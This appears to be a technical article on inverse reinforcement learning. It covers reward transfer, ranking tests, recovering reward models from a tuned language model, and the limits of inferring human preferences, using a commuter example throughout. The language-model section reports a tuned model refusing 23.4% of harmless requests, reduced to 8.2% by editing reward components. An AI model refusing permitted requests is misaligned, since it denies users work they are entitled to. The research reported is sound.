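The joint scheme exposes the swapped reward, but the bakery-only reward passes. Closing the bakery exposes the bakery-only reward, while the swapped reward passes. The bakery-only reward fails there because it values stopping at the newsagent and going straight home equally, so the planner may go home and lose 1. An environment that looks harder can also be an easier test. The additive reward fails badly in the original environment but passes when either shop is closed, because the closure removes the option it overvalues.

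Testers who suspect a particular error in the inferred reward can choose a change to the environment that would reveal it. To judge the result, they need either a true reward that still applies after the change or a demonstrator they can observe in the new environment. Passing the test is weak evidence that the reward will be accurate after changes where the best behaviour depends on other comparisons between outcomes.

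### When transfer is guaranteed

Some errors can be excluded by proof instead of testing. Fu and colleagues consider a true reward $r(s)$ and an inferred reward $r'(s)$ that both depend only on the state and lead to the same maximum entropy policy. The two rewards must then differ by shaping:

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big]-f(s)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Only the term with the average depends on the action, so this average must be the same for all actions. Under AIRL's conditions, deterministic transitions and closely linked states, this forces the potential $f$ to be constant. The inferred reward $r'$ is then the true reward plus a constant, so it leads to the right policy however the transitions change. Conversely, Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, an inferred reward that works under all possible transitions must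 also depend only on the state.

Their theorem allows random outcomes, but its proof requires deterministic ones. For example, if every action leads to one of the same two states with equal probability, the average potential is the same for every action, whatever the two potentials are, so no behaviour can show which state is better.

The commuter's reward depends on the action, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow such rewards but need another assumption. The observer must specify, for each state, the average reward of some fixed mixture of actions:

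$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

The simplest case is the anchor action that economists use, where the mixture contains one action. The two environments must also share states, actions and reward, but the transitions, discount factor and amount of noise may differ. The demonstrator must follow the maximum entropy model in the first environment, and the recorded data must cover the situations that will arise under the new policy.

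More data won't help if the assumption about the mixture is false. In the café example, the demonstrator might be rewarded for hours that begin in the café. An observer who assumes that choosing home is always worth 0 would then recover the reward of 0.9 for choosing the café, which fails after the flood.

Hao and colleagues also compare two ways to do the transfer. The simple way estimates the reward and then plans with it as if it were exact, so an error from the first step causes a proportional error in the new values. Their coupled method removes this proportional effect by solving the equations for both environments together. Ordinary sampling errors remain, and the method needs data from the first environment that cover what the new policy will do in the second. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

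One person's behaviour rarely provides such coverage. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a planner who wants to know how each commuter will travel after a train line closes, when each has used only part of the network. The method assumes that each commuter's choice pattern is a mixture of a few basic patterns shared by all commuters. It can then use other people's choices to infer what a commuter would choose at stations they haven't used, provided that the people who use each station are varied enough to distinguish the basic patterns. Under this condition and the same kind of assumption about average rewards, the paper bounds the loss in the new environment.

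The approach is fast because it runs the slow calculation once per basic pattern rather than once per person. With 128 people, it was up to 13 times as fast as a method that treats everyone separately. The proofs cover an exact version of the method, but all the reported experiments use an approximation whose error is not guaranteed to vanish with more data. In a direct comparison, the approximation had little or no effect on the recovered rewards.

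### Ranking good trajectories above bad ones

A test that needs much less computation is to add up the inferred reward along each recorded trajectory and check whether good trajectories get higher totals than bad ones. It requires no training, only recordings already sorted by quality.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test alongside two others. Its method trains a generative model of the demonstrator's actions, then derives values and then a reward from it. The method doesn't train a policy on the reward during this process, so there is no policy whose success could be mistaken for evidence that the reward is good.

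One test measured how often each inferred reward correctly classified trajectories as high-quality or low-quality, using equal numbers of each from two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place and turning a pen with a robot hand. Guessing would be right half the time. The reward from one competing method, which fits the likelihood of a fixed set of recordings, classified 66% correctly with the pen but only 42.7% with the block.

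On individual moves in the block task, the same reward had a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward and a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, of 0.53. A reward can therefore correlate with the true reward on single moves and still rank whole trajectories worse than chance. One possible reason is that trajectories differ in length. Adding a constant to every move's reward doesn't change the correlation, but it changes the total more for a long trajectory than for a short one. If every move earns something, a slow, clumsy trajectory can outscore a quick one.

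Good correlations don't guarantee a good policy either. Chen and colleagues trained new policies on their own method's frozen rewards in three mazes:

| Maze | Correlation with the true reward | Rank correlation | Success rate of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | **31%** |

The correlations in the small and large mazes are nearly the same, but the success rates differ widely. Larger mazes are harder to learn, so this may be a false negative. Alternatively, a few errors along a long route may be enough to trap the agent. Training a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm would help to separate the two explanations. The success rate also depends on the method's settings. Doubling the required gap in value between demonstrated and slightly altered actions reduced success in the small maze from 98%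 to 61%.

Unlike EPIC, these correlations also change with shaping.

In the errand example, each day is a short trajectory. If the good days are those with one stop and the bad days are those with none or two, the swapped reward ranks every good day above every bad one and gets a perfect score. Its rank correlation with the true reward over the four options is 0.78, close to the values in the table above, but its ordinary correlation is −0.12. Only a comparison between two bad days, one without stops and one with two, reveals the error, so a ranking test is more informative if it includes several grades of failure.

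Mirage would pass even a finely graded test if none of the recordings went near the false goal. Ranking tests a reward only on recorded behaviour, but a policy trained on that reward may behave in ways that none of the recordings show.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Language models are an unusual test case because developers often tune them with a reward model, a network that scores answers. Researchers can treat the tuned model as the demonstrator, infer a reward from its answers, and compare that reward with the reward model used to tune it.

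Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, did this with five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model. They assume that tuning raises the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi_E(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before tuning, $\pi_E$ is the model after it, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the second stays to the first. For each prompt they collect one answer from the tuned model and four from the original, and train a reward network to pick out the tuned model's answer. The original model's probabilities cancel in this comparison, so nobody has to calculate them. What remains undetermined is a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect which answer is best.

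The rank correlation between the recovered and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, depending on the reward model. The paper's introduction gives "at least 0.89", which fits only the best case. The two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of pairs, and their top tenths of answers overlapped by 89% to 93%. Agreement at the top matters most for retraining, because training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, so good results took a lot of data.

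Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model again, this time on the recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it had no preference. A comparison with other methods puts this in context:

| Model | Actual reward | Preferred to the tuned model | KL divergence from the tuned model |
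|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before tuning | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Trained to imitate the tuned model's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.044 |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| Trained directly to prefer tuned answers | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 50% | 0 |

Training on the recovered reward reproduced about 94% of the gain in actual reward. The divergence is less impressive than it looks, because the original model's divergence was only 0.046 and the new model's is about half of that. Direct training on the same kind of answer pairs, without a separate reward network, did slightly better on every measure. Reproducing the model therefore can't show that a separate reward was necessary. Beigi and colleagues value theirs mainly because they can break it into parts and inspect them.

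The retraining used the same original model and training settings, so it resembles training a new policy in the original maze more than in one with the wall moved. Starting from a different model, or using kinds of prompts that weren't used to infer the reward, would be closer to a transfer test. If a model's developers don't publish its actual reward, an outsider could still recover a reward and retrain on it, but couldn't calculate its correlation with the actual one.

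Beigi and colleagues then edited the recovered reward. They split it into thousands of small components, used known examples of bad behaviour to find the components behind it, and trained the tuned model further while penalising those components. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This shows that the components are useful for changing the model. It is weaker evidence about what the original training rewarded, because penalising phrases typical of refusals would probably reduce refusals whatever had caused them.

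## When the demonstrator is a person

When the demonstrator is a person, researchers know neither the reward nor the rule that turns it into actions, whereas in a constructed test they choose both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine the reward in that case, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

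### Behaviour fixes only a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behaviour model a planner and treat it as a second unknown. A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains everything about how rationally the person acts, including every bias. The argument has three steps:

1. What a person does results from a planner and a reward together: $\pi = p(R)$.
2. An observer can learn at most the policy $\pi$. The argument grants the observer perfect knowledge of it in every situation, so more data wouldn't help.
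3. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the policy.

Behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all unless the observer assumes something about the planner. In the errand example, three very different pairs reproduce the commuter's record perfectly:

| Planner | No stop | Bakery only | Newsagent only | Both | Loss from planning with this reward |
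|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a best option, at random if several tie | 0 | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Picks a worst option, at random if several tie | 0 | −1 | −1 | 8 | **9** |
| Makes one stop out of habit, at either shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 9 |

The commuter in the second row dislikes both shops, wants to make two stops, and always acts against these preferences. This sounds absurd only because of what everyone already knows about people.

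Observing behaviour in a new environment can't distinguish the first two rows. Minimising $-R$ is the same as maximising $R$, so these two commuters make the same choices whichever shop closes. This ambiguity is worse than those in earlier sections, many of which an observer could reduce by watching a perfect optimiser in enough different environments.

A cautious learner can't rule out high regret either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has some reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a learner hedges by choosing each of four options equally often. If one option is worth 1 and the rest −1, the learner's average regret is 1.5 out of a possible 2.

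### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

When several explanations fit the data, the usual approach is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so any pair that fits the behaviour is also a program for the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair. The habit needs only a program for the policy and a reward of zero, so it is among the simplest pairs too. This is true even if the commuter really is a maximiser, because the habit's planner can do the maximising internally while its reward stays zero. Changing the sign of both planner and reward takes only a few more symbols, so the minimiser is about as simple as the maximiser.

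Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is *more* complex than the habit, because it has to include how far each action falls short of what the person wanted. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this bias in each case. This is a conjecture supported by examples, but even if it is false, favouring simpler pairs does not rule out the minimiser.

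The length of a program depends on the programming language. The right pair would be the shortest in a language designed to make it so, but someone would need to know the right pair to design that language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the habit. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex excludes the simplest contrived pairs, but leaves others that divide the complexity more evenly.

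### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

The Boltzmann choice model assumes that a person is more likely to choose an action the more reward it leads to. This rules out the possibility that the person is minimising their reward and, in most cases, that their reward is zero everywhere. But an observer using this model treats every frequent action as a preferred one, so if a person keeps making the same mistake, the observer infers that they like the result. Other methods assume a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and infer its strength together with the reward.

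Researchers have also tried to learn the planner. An observer who knew what the commuter wanted on some occasions could learn from them how the commuter plans, then apply the same planner elsewhere. This assumes that the commuter plans the same way in both cases. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

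When a person's actions fit more than one reward, information about *how* they decide can help tell the rewards apart. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. An observer could tell which one she has by knowing how she estimated her chances, since she would expect to win if she judged by the cards alone and to lose if she judged by Bob's confidence. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's hand would also help, if the observer assumes that she then chooses the action that gets her what she wants.

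### Which wrong models are tolerable

Few observers seriously suspect a commuter of minimising. They are more likely to worry that their behaviour model is roughly right but wrong in some details. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data:

| Assumed model | The inferred reward has the right best policies if the person | It ranks *all* policies correctly if the person |
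|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | follows Boltzmann choice with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | follows this model with any amount of noise |
| Perfect optimisation | takes all the best actions and no others | no guarantee |

Boltzmann choice tolerates the most. Suppose the commuter makes each single stop on 40% of days, goes straight home on 5%, and absent-mindedly makes both stops on 15%. This behaviour meets the condition in the middle column, although it isn't Boltzmann choice under the true reward. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ and sets "no stop" to 0 infers a value of $\ln 8\approx2.1$ for each single stop and $\ln 3\approx1.1$ for both. A learner who plans with this reward correctly makes one stop. However, the inferred reward is higher for two stops than for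 none, so if the shops introduce their joint scheme, the learner makes both stops and loses 8.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that nearly correct values would give a similar ranking of policies, but left the question open.

### Small errors with large effects

Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves there is no such guarantee. It measures the inferred reward's error by STARC distance, which puts a constant reward 0.5 away from any informative one.

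The first result concerns small errors in the observed policy. If the policy changes smoothly with the reward, as it does under Boltzmann choice, two rewards with almost opposite rankings can lead to almost identical behaviour. With $\beta=1$, the commuter makes both stops on 23.4% of days under a hundredth of the true reward and on 26.7% under *minus* a hundredth of it. Shrinking the rewards further can make this gap as small as you like. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding 10 to every option's reward makes the rewards large without changing any preference.

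This worst case involves people who hardly care what they do, but an observer can also misjudge a decisive person. Suppose the commuter follows the true reward with $\beta=5$, except that once in 200 days a friend drags them into the second shop. This makes two stops more common than none, so an observer who knows $\beta$ but not about the friend infers a value of about 0.08 for two stops instead of −8. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is about 0.44, close to the distance between a constant reward and the true one.

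The commuter who can walk home directly or through the park illustrates the effect of an error in the discount factor. If the reward for reaching the park rises by $0.9x$ and the reward for the second leg falls by $x$, the changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, the route through the park gains $0.01x$, which is 10 if $x=1{,}000$ and may be enough to reverse the choice of route. An observer who assumes 0.9 when the true factor is 0.89 can't tell from behaviour which $x$ is right. The paper proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more, unless actions have no effect on where the demonstrator ends up.

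However, a small error in the discount factor does serious damage only if the reward has large entries that nearly cancel. If the observer can rule out any $x$ above 10, the change is at most 0.1. The paper acknowledges that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them.

The paper proves the same result for any error in the transition probabilities. This happens because reward can be redistributed over next states, which is also why three different rewards looked alike in the bus example until the service got worse.

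### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues found a worst case in which a small error in the assumed model of the person produces a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and one parameter determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but greatly overrates those in a tiny interval next to 1, so they pick 1. The observer infers that they prefer high numbers. Narrowing the interval brings the person's policy closer to the assumed model, but the inferred parameter stays at the wrong end of its range.

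Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely and prove a reassuring result under further assumptions. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, and KL the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's in the states the person visits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

$c$ measures how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as the parameters change. The curve must always bend the same way. This condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data best.

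The bound is weak for options that people rarely choose. In the errand example, if $\beta=1$ and the value of two stops is the only unknown, $c$ is at most about 1/19,000. A divergence of 0.001 nats then allows an error of about 6 in that value.

The first experiments used three small grids, where a simulated demonstrator could take a nearby reward of 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went wrong 30% of the time. The demonstrator either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Small divergences from the observer's assumptions led to small errors in the inferred value. The same was true in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from the flights of pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still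 learning.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy all the players' flights and treated it as the true human policy. Their assumed model of human behaviour mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. They inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the human policy's share of the mixture increased.

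This is good evidence that improving the behaviour model improves the inference when the reward has a single unknown number. It doesn't test the ambiguities behind the negative theorems, because moving a landing pad can't have the same effect as shaping. The researchers could build the accurate model only because they knew where the players were trying to land.

Larger errors in the model of the demonstrator do more harm. *Human irrationality* tested simulated demonstrators with various biases in random environments and a driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice made the inferences much worse. In many cases, though, assuming the right *type* of bias gave much better results, even if the assumed strength was wrong. An observer who suspects that drivers look only a short distance ahead may therefore do better to guess that distance roughly than to leave the bias out.

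### Beliefs that look like preferences

People act on what they believe their actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust say that economists and machine learning researchers both aim to infer preferences from choices that maximise expected reward *given the person's beliefs*. If the observer assumes the wrong beliefs, the inferred preferences will be wrong too.

A commuter values an on-time bus at 2, a late one at −8 and walking at 0. They take the bus because they believe that nine in ten are on time, which would make it worth 1. Only half are on time, so the bus is really worth −3. An observer who knows the real figure, and assumes that the commuter does too, concludes that a late bus can't be worse than −2. The commuter seems not to mind lateness much, when in fact they hate it and are misinformed about how often it happens. Showing the commuter the punctuality records would distinguish the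 two explanations, because a misinformed commuter would start walking.

Such errors are common. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimated their control over chance events.

Kang points out that occasional deviations are also ambiguous, because an observer can't tell from recorded behaviour whether they come from circumstances the observer missed or from randomness in the choice itself. If the commuter goes straight home when it rains, a machine that tries to help by treating this as a random error and directing the commuter to the bakery makes the commuter worse off.

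### Imperfect demonstrators

Sometimes the observer knows roughly how good each demonstrator is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this knowledge without assuming a model of how people make mistakes. Their method first scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. It takes an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

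In the errand example, adding 8 to every true value and dividing by 26 gives 0.31 for no stop, 0.35 for each single stop and 0 for both. Suppose the observer also watches a neighbour with the same reward who always walks straight home, and knows that the neighbour's shortfall is at most 0.04. Under the swapped reward, the shortfall would be 0.35 on the same scale, so the method rejects that reward. The observer can learn from the neighbour's imperfect behaviour, but not from the commuter's perfect behaviour, that going straight home is nearly as good as the best option. A constant reward still passes, as do nearly constant rewards that rank two stops slightly above none, so the method needs further rules to exclude uninformative answers.

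Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, as long as the limits are correct. Under a condition on how varied the demonstrators are, the set can come close to the set an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. They also construct data on which the error of a maximum entropy method and a ranking method stays above a fixed minimum, while their own method's error bound becomes as small as they like. In experiments with a gridworld and language-model training, their method outperformed the baselines.

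The method's weak point is the limit on the shortfall, because someone who doesn't know the reward has to know how much value a demonstrator loses. If the neighbour always made both stops and the observer still set the limit at 0.04, the method would reject the true reward.

### People with different aims

Kim and colleagues assume that all demonstrators share one reward. The taxi study also used a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, and Hong and colleagues combined the flights of ten players. Pooling demonstrators is reasonable when they all have the same goal, but it can also produce a reward that fits none of them.

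Suppose the errand record comes from two people who walk home on alternate days. One values the bakery at 1 and the newsagent at −1, and the other has the opposite values. The pooled record is identical to the original commuter's, so the observer infers one person who likes both shops equally. If the bakery closes, this reward predicts a visit to the newsagent every day, but on half the days the person who likes the bakery goes straight home.

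Labelling each day with the person's name exposes the problem, because a separate reward for each person then predicts every choice. This raises the best possible log-likelihood from −0.693 to 0 nats per day. But if a single machine has to serve both people, separate rewards don't settle what it should do. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

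### Artificial and human demonstrations

Most of the method comparisons in earlier sections used artificial demonstrators. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues as their evidence that data from artificial demonstrators differ from human data. The method that ranks first in these comparisons may therefore not rank first when the demonstrators are people.

In the errand example, the friend's interference can change which of two methods is better. One method infers the full Boltzmann reward, while a cruder one identifies only the most common choices. With an artificial commuter, the first method is better because it also ranks the remaining options correctly. With the commuter whose friend occasionally interferes, the first method ranks two stops above no stops with high confidence, while the cruder method does not rank those options.

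The order can also change from one set of human data to another, as it did for the path and action models of route choice. The road-crossing study found a benefit from allowing for varying foresight, but this benefit would not appear with artificial demonstrators who all plan equally far ahead.

### Checks on human data

Without a true reward to compare against, researchers can still test an inferred reward by holding back whole kinds of situations instead of random days. If they fit a reward to days when both shops were open and test it on days when the bakery was closed, they can discover that the pooled reward doesn't describe any one person. Testing on days after the bus company publishes its punctuality figures would show whether the commuter was misinformed. No such test can detect someone who minimises the opposite reward, because they behave exactly like someone who maximises the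 original reward in every situation.

If a reward fitted to one driver predicts that driver's new trips no better than a reward fitted to someone else, it has captured nothing specific to the driver. One person's choices also vary, even in the same situation, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. This is why even a perfect copy of the commuter's policy predicts only half of the choices.

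Researchers can also ask the commuter questions. The answer to "Would you rather go straight home or stop at both shops?" distinguishes the true reward from the swapped one. They can ask about beliefs too, such as how often the commuter thinks the bus is late.

The demonstrator's answers can be unstable or wrong, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer can check how stable an answer is by asking the same thing in different orders and asking about concrete choices. But answering is also behaviour, so a commuter who always acts against their own wishes would give the wrong answer every time. Even a stable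 answer is evidence of what a person wants only if the observer assumes that the person is trying to say what they want.
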